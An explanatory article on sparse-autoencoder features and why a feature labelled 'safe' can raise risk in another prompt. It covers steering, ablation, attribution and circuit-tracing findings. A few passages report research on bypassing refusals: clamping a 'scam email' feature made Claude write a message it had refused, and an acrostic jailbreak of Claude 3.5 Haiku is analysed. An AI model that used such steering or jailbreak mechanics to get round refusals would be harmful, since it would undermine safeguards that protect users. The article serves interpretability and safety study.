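# Why a model feature labelled "safe" can raise risk in a different prompt

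## What is a feature, and how does it come to be called "safe" or "risky"?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few simple parts, called features. A big SAE has millions of features, and each has an activation value, usually zero, on every token (a word or piece of a word) that the language model reads or writes. People give features labels such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code", and those related to harm may be labelled "safe", "risky" or "refusal". Engineers can turn a feature up or down while the model runs, and its label can lead them to strengthen a feature that sounds good or suppress one that sounds bad.

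As a hypothetical example, suppose a feature activates on warnings, such as the small print on a medicine bottle, a notice on a ladder, or a chemistry teacher telling a class what never to mix. A researcher reads these examples, labels the feature "safety warnings" and counts it as safe. Later, someone strengthens the feature while the model answers a user who wants to hurt a person with what is in the bathroom cabinet. This may push the model towards refusing, but it may also push the model towards naming the danger, because warnings normally do. The label correctly describes the texts the researcher read, but the researcher can't tell from it which effect strengthening the feature will have on this request.

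### The residual stream and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the vector after the last layer. Below, h stands for the vector at one token and one layer.

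Looking for whatever makes a single neuron fire often fails to show what the neuron represents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a very small one-layer language model and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to two or more unrelated things is called polysemantic, and its activation value alone is not enough to tell which of them is present.

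The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, made from a mixture of many neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because the model's directions are not all exactly at right angles, activity along one shows up faintly along others, which is called interference. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that the extra directions help more than the interference hurts only if each direction is rarely active. Each neuron contributes to many directions, so it looks incoherent when a researcher views it alone.

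Training can give a neuron two meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The team ran into this problem when they tried to build models without superposition, and they switched to breaking down the activity of a finished model.

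### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes an activation value for every feature i:

f_i(h) = ReLU(w_i · h + b_i)

Here w_i is a vector of learned weights, b_i is a learned bias, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ f_i(h) d_i

The vector d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, which the feature adds to the sum whenever it is active, and b_dec is a fixed offset. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained, the SAE learns by minimising the average of

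‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i(h) ‖d_i‖

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. Neither term accounts for safety or for what the language model goes on to do with h.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the residual stream hold two numbers and let the SAE have three features, with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.8, 0.6). For simplicity each encoder weight vector equals the matching decoder direction, every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder offset is (0.3, 0.4). On a token where h = (3, 2), the encoder gives f₁ = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and f₂ = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. For feature 3 the sum is −2.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 = −1.7, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder returns

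(0.3, 0.4) + 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (2.8, 1.9)

Two active features out of three have rebuilt the activity, with an error of (0.2, 0.1).

Real SAEs are much larger and leave more of the model's activity unexplained. Templeton and colleagues trained three of them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The rest belongs to no feature, so it has no label. The SAEs also missed some concepts. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. The features also depend on the size of the SAE. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven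 in the largest. A label such as "safe" therefore applies to a feature that another SAE, trained on the same model, might have divided differently.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activity while it runs:

h′ = h + α d

The number α is the dose. In the toy case, a dose of 4 along d₁ turns (3, 2) into (7, 2). A dose of −4 turns it into (−1, 2), and if the encoder reads this new vector, the activation of feature 3 rises from zero to 0.8 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.5, even though the dose was applied only along d₁. A change along one feature's direction can alter another feature's activation when the two directions are not at right angles.

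Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping. They fixed a feature at a chosen value c on every token, left the reconstruction error unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. This amounts to steering with a dose of c − f_i(h), which is smaller where the feature was already active. They expressed c as a multiple of the largest activation they had seen for the feature, typically between −10 and 10. Interesting results usually required values outside the feature's normal range, which the team suspected was because they changed one feature alone, while related features normally tend to be active together. At extreme values, around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Steering can therefore show how adding more of a direction changes the output, but it can't by itself show that the model uses the direction in the same way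 at ordinary strength.

Ablation means setting a feature to zero, or removing its direction, and measuring what changes. In the toy case, ablating feature 1 subtracts 2.5 × (1, 0) and leaves (0.5, 2). If the output changes, the feature's activity was contributing to it on this prompt. If nothing changes, the feature may be idle, or other features may carry the same information.

In activation patching, a researcher replaces one of a model's internal values with the value from another run, or with a group average. For example, they might run the model on a request it refuses and a similar one it grants, copy one feature's value from the granted run into the refused run, and check whether the model still refuses. Patching tests whether the difference between the two inputs affects the output through that value.

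A feature's activation can be a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature on two short prompts and found a correlation of 0.12 between activation and ablation effect. The correlation was 0.81 for attribution, which estimates the ablation effect from the model's gradients (how steeply the output changes with small changes inside the model). One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant had played basketball. The "California" feature ranked 97th by activation but was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento. Two prompts are a small sample, and the team described the basketball case as somewhat cherry-picked, but the results show that the most active features don't always have the largest effect on the output.

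### Three routes to a label

The most common way to name a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and write down what they have in common. A label chosen this way means that a certain subject is probably present when the feature is strongly active.

Bricken and colleagues tested this sort of label in two ways. One of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which, and Claude, a language model, wrote descriptions of features and then used each description to predict where the feature would fire on new text. Both tests sampled the whole range of activation values, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. Features did much better than neurons. The human scorer gave features a median of 12 and neurons a median of 0, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.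 The team also studied one feature, which they labelled "Arabic script", more closely. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post on the 2024 paper, argues that names taken from strong examples are falsely reassuring. Its author estimates from a graph that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than a tenth of the cases in which that feature is active. Templeton and colleagues accepted that weak activations are less specific, but argued that large activations have the most effect on behaviour. There is a good argument for this in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is close to proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues conceded that they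 had only heuristic reasons to expect the same in deeper models.

Labels can also come from comparing two groups of outputs, such as harmful and harmless answers. For each feature, the researcher subtracts the average activation on the harmless answers from the average on the harmful ones. Features with a large positive difference are labelled "risky", and those with a large negative difference are labelled "safe". Templeton and colleagues did something similar with inputs. They often kept only the features that were active on every prompt about a topic and inactive on a set of comparison prompts, and they found their "unsafe code" feature by training a simple classifier on examples of secure and vulnerable code. This kind of label is a claim about a readout, meaning that the feature helps to tell the groups apart and so can be used to estimate the behaviour. If the harmful answers also happen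 to be longer or contain more chemistry, the feature may be tracking length or chemistry.

Researchers can also label a feature by steering or ablating it and naming it after the change in behaviour. When the 2024 paper's "scam email" feature was clamped to 10 times its maximum, Claude wrote a message demanding money that it had otherwise refused to write. This supports the causal claim that clamping this feature to this strength, in this prompt, changed the output in this way. The label "risky" leaves out the strength, the prompt and the specific change.

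The three labels can disagree. Templeton and colleagues reported a general harm feature that is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Judged by those examples, the feature is very risky. Yet when a user asked how to synthesize methamphetamine and the model began its answer with "I", this feature had the largest attribution of all for the next word, "cannot". By that estimate, suppressing the feature as dangerous would have weakened a refusal. A contrast could give either label, depending on the groups compared. The feature would mark danger if requests about drugs were compared with requests about cooking, but it might well mark refusal if refusals were compared with recipes. The evidence covers one word in one prompt, and attribution is only a linear approximation of what ablation would do. Still, it fits a simple account in which a model has to represent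 the harm in a request in order to refuse it.

Another of their features shows that a reassuring label can leave a feature's effect unclear. It fires on discussions of gender disparities in the professions, and the team called it "gender bias awareness". When they clamped it on while Claude continued a sentence about asking a nurse a question, Claude tended to use female pronouns and remarked that nursing had historically been a female profession. The team took this to show that the label matched the effect, and the two do match in topic. But a reader who thought "awareness" meant that the feature reduces bias would have expected a different result.

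### What the 2023 and 2024 papers claimed, and what they warned about

The early papers did not rely on examples alone. Bricken and colleagues required that people be able to interpret both when a good feature is active and what it does downstream, and that the two interpretations be consistent. The Arabic feature met this standard. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and pinning it at its maximum changed how the model continued a plain list of numbers, in line with the label. However, they acknowledged that they had chosen their detailed examples for ease of analysis.

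Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model and to questions of harm. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in the longer list of safety-relevant features at the end of their paper, and people wrote a few. These labels were based on example texts from public web data, which included no conversations in the format people use with Claude, whereas the steering experiments used that format. The team reasonably counted it in their favour that the labels matched the steering effects in the cases they showed. But those cases were selected, and most used only one prompt, so they do not establish how often labels and effects agree.

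The paper cautions against reading much into the mere existence of a feature for lying, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. It adds that the activation of a feature about dangerous AI does not imply that the model has malicious goals, because the model might use such a feature to explain that its training has made it harmless. The team wrote that example texts "do not establish causal links to model behaviors", because a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function. They also said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. They said they might have misled themselves in cases where a feature's downstream effects differ from what its activation pattern would suggest, among other ways, though they had seen no evidence of this at the time. The harm feature behind "cannot" appears in the same paper, and whether it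 counts as such a case depends on whether one expected a feature for harm to produce harm.

### Several meanings, or one meaning with several effects

A label can mislead in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, the feature may be polysemantic, so that the label describes one of its meanings and misses another. A wider sample of texts would expose this mistake. Second, the feature may respond to only one thing, as the label says, but have effects that depend on context, because later layers combine it with the rest of the prompt. Reading more texts would not help in this case, because the label already describes the activations correctly.

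Much work on SAEs assumes that each feature represents one thing that a person can understand in isolation. A forum post, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, calls this the monosemanticity assumption. Even when a feature does have a single meaning, that does not guarantee that it will have the same effect in every prompt.

The 2024 paper describes a "code error" feature that fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid arguments, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. These cases share one broad meaning. When the team clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum on a short Python session containing a bug, Claude printed the result that correct code would have given. When they added one more three-character input marker to the end of the prompt, with the feature clamped to the same value, Claude rewrote the faulty function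 instead. Both effects fit the label, and the team noted that the rewriting was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner compared two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both fired on the word "green", and the examples that activated them most strongly looked much alike. When the prompt asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the second changed nothing. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green (the code software uses to specify a colour), inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as preliminary, and it could be argued that the second feature should have been labelled "green, as a hex code" all along. Either way, a researcher who had tested only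 the question about grass would have concluded that the second feature did nothing. A sign reversal, in which the same change to the same feature lowers a behaviour in one prompt and raises it in another, would be a stronger finding, and this experiment does not show one.

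## How can the same feature have opposite effects in two prompts?

Steering adds the same vector to the residual stream regardless of the prompt. But the later layers respond to the sum of that vector and what the model has computed from the prompt, so the same feature can lower risk in one prompt and raise it in another, even if its label is accurate.

### The gradient argument

Let m be a number that measures a behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model complies with a harmful request (the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing). If everything else in the prompt stays fixed, m is a function of the vector h at the point where the researcher steers. For a small dose α along the decoder direction d,

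m(h + αd) − m(h) ≈ α (d · g), where g = ∇m(h)

The gradient g lists how steeply m rises with each number in h. The direction d is the same in every prompt because it is fixed after the SAE is trained. The gradient depends on h and on the other tokens, so it differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose d = (1, 0), and g is (−2, 1) in one prompt and (0.5, 3) in another. A dose of 0.1 changes m by −0.2 in the first prompt and by +0.05 in the second.

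A feature can have opposite effects in two prompts only if m is nonlinear, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Let δ be the difference between the vectors h in two prompts that are otherwise alike, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of m, which describes how the slope in one direction changes as h moves in another. Going from one prompt to the other changes the slope along d by about dᵀHδ. The slope changes sign if this change has the opposite sign to the original slope and a larger magnitude.

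The second derivatives also matter when the context stays the same and the dose grows:

m(h + αd) − m(h) ≈ α (d · g) + ½ α² dᵀHd

The second term grows with the square of the dose, so it is negligible for small doses unless the slope d · g is close to zero. If the two terms have opposite signs, they cancel when α = −2(d · g)/(dᵀHd), and beyond that dose the total effect has the opposite sign. For example, with a slope of −1 and a curvature dᵀHd of 0.5, the terms cancel at a dose of 4.

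### A toy model

A model with one feature and one context shows both kinds of reversal. Let the risk of a bad answer be

m = −f + 2·ReLU(f + c − 1)

Here f is the feature's activation, and c is 1 if a certain context is present and 0 otherwise. The first term lowers the risk by f. The second term comes from a later unit that adds f and c and becomes active only when their sum exceeds 1.

| f | Risk when c = 0 | Risk when c = 1 |
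|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | +1 | +3 |

When c = 0, raising f from 0 to 1 leaves the later unit at ReLU(0) = 0, so only the first term changes the risk, by −1. When c = 1, the same increase raises the later unit from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the risk. The first term still subtracts 1, so the risk rises by 1. In the earlier "safety warnings" example, the first term would be the push towards refusing, the second would be the push towards naming the danger, and c = 1 would mean that the user wants to know what is dangerous. If c is usually 0 across a set of prompts, the feature's average effect would be negative even though it raises the risk when c = 1.

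Increasing f too far can also reverse the sign of the effect without any change of context, as the left-hand column shows. With c = 0, the risk falls until f = 1, returns to its starting value at f = 2 and reaches +1 at f = 3. A researcher who tried only f = 2 would conclude that the feature has no effect, but it has two effects that cancel at that value. The result of ablation also depends on the feature's original value. With c = 0, setting the feature to zero raises the risk if f was 1 and lowers it if f was 3.

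The second-order formula would not have predicted the reversal in the left-hand column. At f = 0 and c = 0, the slope is −1, and the curvature is 0 because a ReLU is a straight line on either side of its threshold. Measurements at one point can't reveal a threshold further along, so the researcher has to test the dose they intend to use.

### Direct and indirect paths

The two terms of the toy model correspond to two ways in which a feature can affect a transformer's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, divided the paths from one feature to a later one into three kinds:

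- On a residual-direct path, the later feature reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. The strength of the connection is a dot product of decoder and encoder vectors, so it is the same in every prompt.
- On an attention-direct path, attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, carries the earlier feature's contribution to another token. How much arrives depends on the attention pattern in that prompt.
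- An indirect path runs through other features, which may be active in one prompt and inactive in another.

Each token in the vocabulary has a score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability. A feature in one of the last layers changes each logit by roughly its activation times a fixed weight, so its effect is less likely to reverse sign between prompts, particularly if the researcher measures the difference between two logits. Earlier features have more layers after them in which the rest of the prompt can alter their effect.

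A feature's effect can keep the same sign across prompts and still be the opposite of what its label suggests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) often found features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that typically fire just before a particular token, such as "Austin", but have strong negative weights to that token. They suspected that these features regulate the model's confidence, though they were unsure. Someone who labelled such a feature "about to say Austin" and strengthened it would lower the logit for "Austin" by the direct path, and that effect would not reverse between prompts.

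A feature's indirect effects, which pass through later features, are important. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features, a measure that counted multi-step paths predicted the change in output much better than direct connections alone or activation strength did. For example, one feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 helps the model to compute 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in text that does not look like arithmetic, including a table of astronomical observation times. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. The feature does the same calculation in each case, but the prompt determines how the model uses the result. Suppressing the feature in the citation had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but its indirect effect through later features was enough to change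 the prediction. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998.

### Two cases from circuit tracing

Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's features for "4 + 5" had two opposing effects when it correctly completed the Python line `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. They traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the others and to the output. By default, the "4 + 5" features promote 9, which is the wrong answer here. They also activate later features that use 9 as a step towards 27, and this second effect depends on cues in the prompt that the calculation has another step.

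As in the toy model, one effect is always present and the context switches on another. Promoting 9 makes the correct answer more likely after `4 + 5 =` but less likely after `(4 + 5) * 3 ==`, where whether strengthening the features would help overall depends on which path is stronger. The case therefore establishes effects that could produce a sign reversal, but it includes no measurement of one. It also rests on an attribution graph, which the team treated as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention. They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

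In another case from the same paper, the features do the same job in every prompt, but the consequences are good in one and bad in another. The team found "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the model recognises the subject of the question, "known answer" features suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, and inhibiting the "known answer" features sometimes made it express uncertainty. Asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, the model declined to answer. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport instead.

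The "known answer" features can cause the same error without any steering. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of these features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and when the team inhibited them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. So if m measures whether the model says something false, these features lower m when the fact is familiar and raise it when only the name is. This is closer to the problem with a "safe" label, because an engineer might well strengthen a "known answer" feature hoping for more reliable answers.

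The interventions needed strengths well above the features' natural activations, which the team took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also activated features for unfamiliar names in the Jordan prompt and got no refusal, but this null result is not evidence of an opposite effect.

### How attention can change the sign

A transformer has several components that can make the gradient depend on the prompt in this way. Attention is one of them. Each attention layer contains many attention heads, which score pairs of tokens to decide where to fetch information from. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain, in a standard attention layer the score is

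s = h_qᵀ W h_k

where h_q is the vector at the token doing the looking, h_k is the vector at the token it might look at, and W is a fixed matrix. If a researcher adds αd to h_q, the score changes by α dᵀWh_k. That quantity can be positive for one h_k and negative for another, so the same feature can draw attention towards a token in one prompt and away from it in the next. The scores also compete. More attention to one token means less to the others, including tokens that the dose did not affect directly.

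A feature can represent an operation whose result depends on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand", meaning big. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features at the final token, the model offered synonyms of "small" instead. In a related experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot". The "opposite" features therefore promote no particular word. If m were the logit of "large", strengthening them would presumably raise m when the prompt asks for the opposite of "small" and lower it when the prompt asks for the opposite of "large". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues more generally that a feature may support the same operation, such as copying, on whatever values the context supplies. It proposes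 intervening on the feature in several contexts and comparing the effects, because those effects may not share a single direction among the output logits.

A later layer might combine a feature for poison with a feature for a user's request in one prompt, and with a feature for a doctor's advice in another. Such combinations could reverse the feature's effect depending on negation, who is speaking, or whether the text describes a danger or asks for it. These explanations are plausible but haven't been measured, since the experiments with opposites concern vocabulary.

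The measured effect of removing a feature can depend on whether attention patterns are allowed to change. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, that hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply, then started its next sentence with "However" and refused. When the team set the "new sentence" features to zero and held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly skipped the "However" and refused directly. When they set the same features to zero but let the attention patterns change, the model continued to comply. The result comes from a single jailbreak, but it shows that an analysis that leaves out attention can predict the wrong sign for a feature's effect.

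### Other features can hide an effect or produce one

The rest of the model can also compensate for a change. In one experiment on attention, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to change the model's prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suggested that later heads attend to the missing information when earlier ones stop. An intervention on one feature may therefore appear to do nothing because another part of the model has compensated for it.

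Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a similar dependence among three features whose directions are nearly at right angles. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength made the model fill those tasks with placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount did not cause this damage, and the contrast held on all three models they tested. So the effect of suppressing a feature can depend on the state of features with quite different directions, although here the effect appears only in combination and does not reverse sign.

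There is weaker evidence of an interaction that does involve sign. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a second SAE to find features for combinations of other features in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. He clamped one of these features and measured the logits of four sets of words, which were formal or casual and emotional or neutral. The logits of casual, emotional words such as "totally" moved in the opposite direction, and the interaction between formality and emotion was statistically significant (p = 0.027). However, Claflin had picked the feature out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to formality and emotion, which makes that p-value less convincing. He also compared different output words rather than different prompts.

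### Normalisation and saturation

Most transformers normalise the residual stream, or rescale it, before each layer uses it. In a simple version, each layer receives the residual stream vector h divided by its length. Adding to one direction then weakens all the others, because the rescaled vector always has length 1.

Normalisation alone can reverse the sign of a feature's effect. Suppose h has two numbers, x and y, and a later layer computes a refusal score of 0.5x + y from the normalised vector, so that both numbers seem to favour refusal. In a prompt where h = (0, 4), the score is 4/4 = 1. Adding 1 to x gives (1, 4), which has a length of about 4.12, and the score rises to about 1.09. In a prompt where h = (3, 4), the score starts at 5.5/5 = 1.1. Adding 1 to x gives (4, 4), with a length of about 5.66, and the score falls to about 1.06. In the second prompt x was already large, so increasing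 it mainly reduced the normalised value of y, which has more weight in the score. This is why the direct path from a late layer to a logit is only nearly fixed.

The last step, in which the model turns logits into probabilities, adds a complication of its own. Suppose a unit of dose raises the logit of each token z by a fixed amount u_z. For a small dose, the probability p_z changes by about

α p_z (u_z − ū)

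where ū is the average of u over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability only if its logit rises faster than this average. Take a dose that raises the logit of token A by 2 per unit, that of token B by 1, and the rest by nothing. If A has a probability of 1% and B has 9%, the average is 0.11, and B initially gains about 8 percentage points per unit of dose. If A has 90% and B still has 9%, the average is 1.89, and B loses about 8 points per unit. The effect on the logits is identical in the two prompts, yet B's probability moves in opposite directions.

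Increasing the dose can produce the same reversal within one prompt. Starting from the 1% and 9% case, B rises to about 32% at a dose of 2.25 and then falls as A overtakes it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this kind of change mathematically, assuming that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. It describes a range of doses over which the probabilities of off-target tokens start to fall while those of the target tokens are still rising. A researcher who tracks a single token's probability may therefore see a reversal that would not appear in the difference between two logits. If the model already refuses almost every time, a dose that favours refusal can raise the probability of refusal only slightly.

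### States the model never reaches by itself

Strong steering can also put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Training did little to shape the model's behavior in such states, and connections that are normally harmless can start to affect it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that interference can leave a large weight between two features that are never active together in real data. The weight normally has no effect, but steering strong enough to activate one feature in a prompt where the other is active would give it one.

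*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found that, in a one-layer transformer, the largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths normally outweigh it. The paper also found that a single weight, although its size and sign are fixed, typically improves the model's predictions on some tokens and worsens them on others.

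A description that holds near the model's normal state may therefore fail to predict the effect of a large change. Ameisen and colleagues likened the model underlying an attribution graph to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate close to one point and less so further away. When they made the same changes to this approximate model and to the real one, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

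Negative doses carry a particular risk because an SAE feature's activation is never negative without intervention. In the toy model with c = 1, pushing f from 0 down to −1 gives a risk of 1 + 2·ReLU(−1) = +1, the same increase as pushing it up to 1. Reversing a decoder direction also doesn't necessarily produce the opposite concept. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a method for translating a decoder direction into words. Reversing the sign changed one direction's description from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan", and another's from "recent events and time" to "dates and years". Neither reversed meaning is the opposite of the original, although these are descriptions of directions, not measurements of behaviour.

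Features with opposite functions need not point in opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues found that the decoder directions of their synonym and antonym features were at most slightly opposed. In a related study of grammar, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Solinsky and Pakhomov removed plural features from the subject of phrases such as "the men in the park", and Pythia-70M, a very small open model, switched to singular verbs. Singular features were less effective at controlling the verb, and two larger models gave similar results. They concluded that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. If a model represents harm in the same lopsided way, subtracting a "risky" feature and adding a "safe" one would be different interventions, and testing one would not establish the effect of the other.

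## Does the feature have several meanings, or one meaning put to several uses?

A feature whose effect reverses between two prompts may be polysemantic (have more than one meaning), or it may have one meaning that later layers use differently. An engineer may be able to fix a feature with two meanings by splitting it into two features, but splitting won't help if the feature has only one meaning.

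### Why SAE features are still polysemantic

SAEs were meant to remove polysemanticity, but a feature with two meanings can still do well on both terms of their training loss.

One obstacle to giving each concept its own feature is the size of the SAE, which needs at least as many features as there are concepts (*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, 2026). Nobody knows how many concepts a layer of a real model represents. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) explain that if an SAE has too few features, some concepts have to share a feature or go without one, and if it has too many, some features never fire or duplicate others.

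Suppose the vector for the word "cookies" is (3, 1) in a recipe and (3, −1) in a text about web browsers. One feature with the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 3 reconstructs both as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the sparsity penalty λ is also 1, the loss on each token is 1 + 3 = 4. Two features, each pointing along one of the vectors, would have no error and an activation of √10, so the loss would be about 3.16. The SAE would therefore separate the two kinds of cookie if it had a spare feature. But the extra feature would lower the loss by only 0.84 on each of these tokens, and it might lower the loss more if it represented a concept that has no feature.

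According to the literature review in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) showed that pushing an SAE towards features with single meanings makes it reconstruct the model's activity less accurately and use more active features.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as the "San Francisco" feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet. The narrower features rarely fire together because the sparsity penalty discourages overlap.

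*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a way to detect splitting in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, using only k of the SAE's features. Adding a second feature barely improved the classifier's score for N but raised it sharply for L, so the information about L was divided between at least two features. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active features. Someone who found only one of the L features might label it "starts with L" even though it doesn't activate on many words that start with L.

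Absorption leaves a more confusing gap. A general feature stays silent on certain specific cases because a more specific feature has taken over its job. For example, a "Paris" feature may absorb the information that the word starts with P. It happens in these steps:

1. The token "Paris" calls for one unit along a direction for "starts with P" and one unit along a direction for the city. Assume for simplicity that the two directions are at right angles.
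2. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, their activations add up to 2, and so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.
3. If the "Paris" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector alone, with an activation of √2. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is just as good.
4. Training therefore favours a "starts with P" feature that fires on "piano" and "pepper" but not on "Paris".

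The label "starts with P" is wrong for "Paris", even though the word starts with P. Ablating the feature would remove the first-letter information from "piano" but leave it in "Paris". Steering with the "Paris" feature would add some of that first-letter information along with the city.

The same thing could happen with harm, although none of these studies measured such a case. If a feature for a particular poison absorbed part of a general "harmful request" feature, the general feature would not activate on requests about that poison. An engineer who suppressed the poison feature to stop the model discussing the poison might then remove the information the model needed to refuse.

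### Separating "cookies" from "cookies"

Researchers can use words with several senses to test whether features follow meaning or only spelling. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that contain the same word. In one pair, "space" means the place where astronauts walk in the first sentence and a gap between someone's teeth in the second, which count as different meanings. Another pair uses "space" for the gap between the teeth and for an open area in the jungle, which count as the same meaning. A good SAE should represent the word differently in the first pair and similarly in the second. The test revealed limitations in most of the common types of SAE, according to the same literature review.

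Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent features from merging in the first place. He built on a 2024 experiment by Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, who trained a small second SAE to rebuild the decoder directions of a finished one. It rebuilt the direction of an "Einstein" feature from parts that meant "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson trained the two SAEs together, so that the small one could influence the main one. For each decoder direction dᵢ, the small SAE produces a reconstruction d̂ᵢ, and the main SAE pays a penalty of

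pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

The constant σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1, a squared error of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.90, and a squared error of 1 gives 0.37. The main SAE can lower its penalty by moving a direction so that the small SAE can't easily build it from shared parts. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the small one, which learns to rebuild the new directions.

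Levinson compared the result with an ordinary SAE trained on the same data. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature of the ordinary SAE fired on both baked cookies and browser cookies. The jointly trained SAE had one feature for the food and two for cookies that track people on the web. In GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, one feature of the ordinary SAE fired on three uses of "let": making a suggestion ("Let's go"), changing the subject ("Let me now turn to") and giving permission. The jointly trained SAE had a separate feature for each use.

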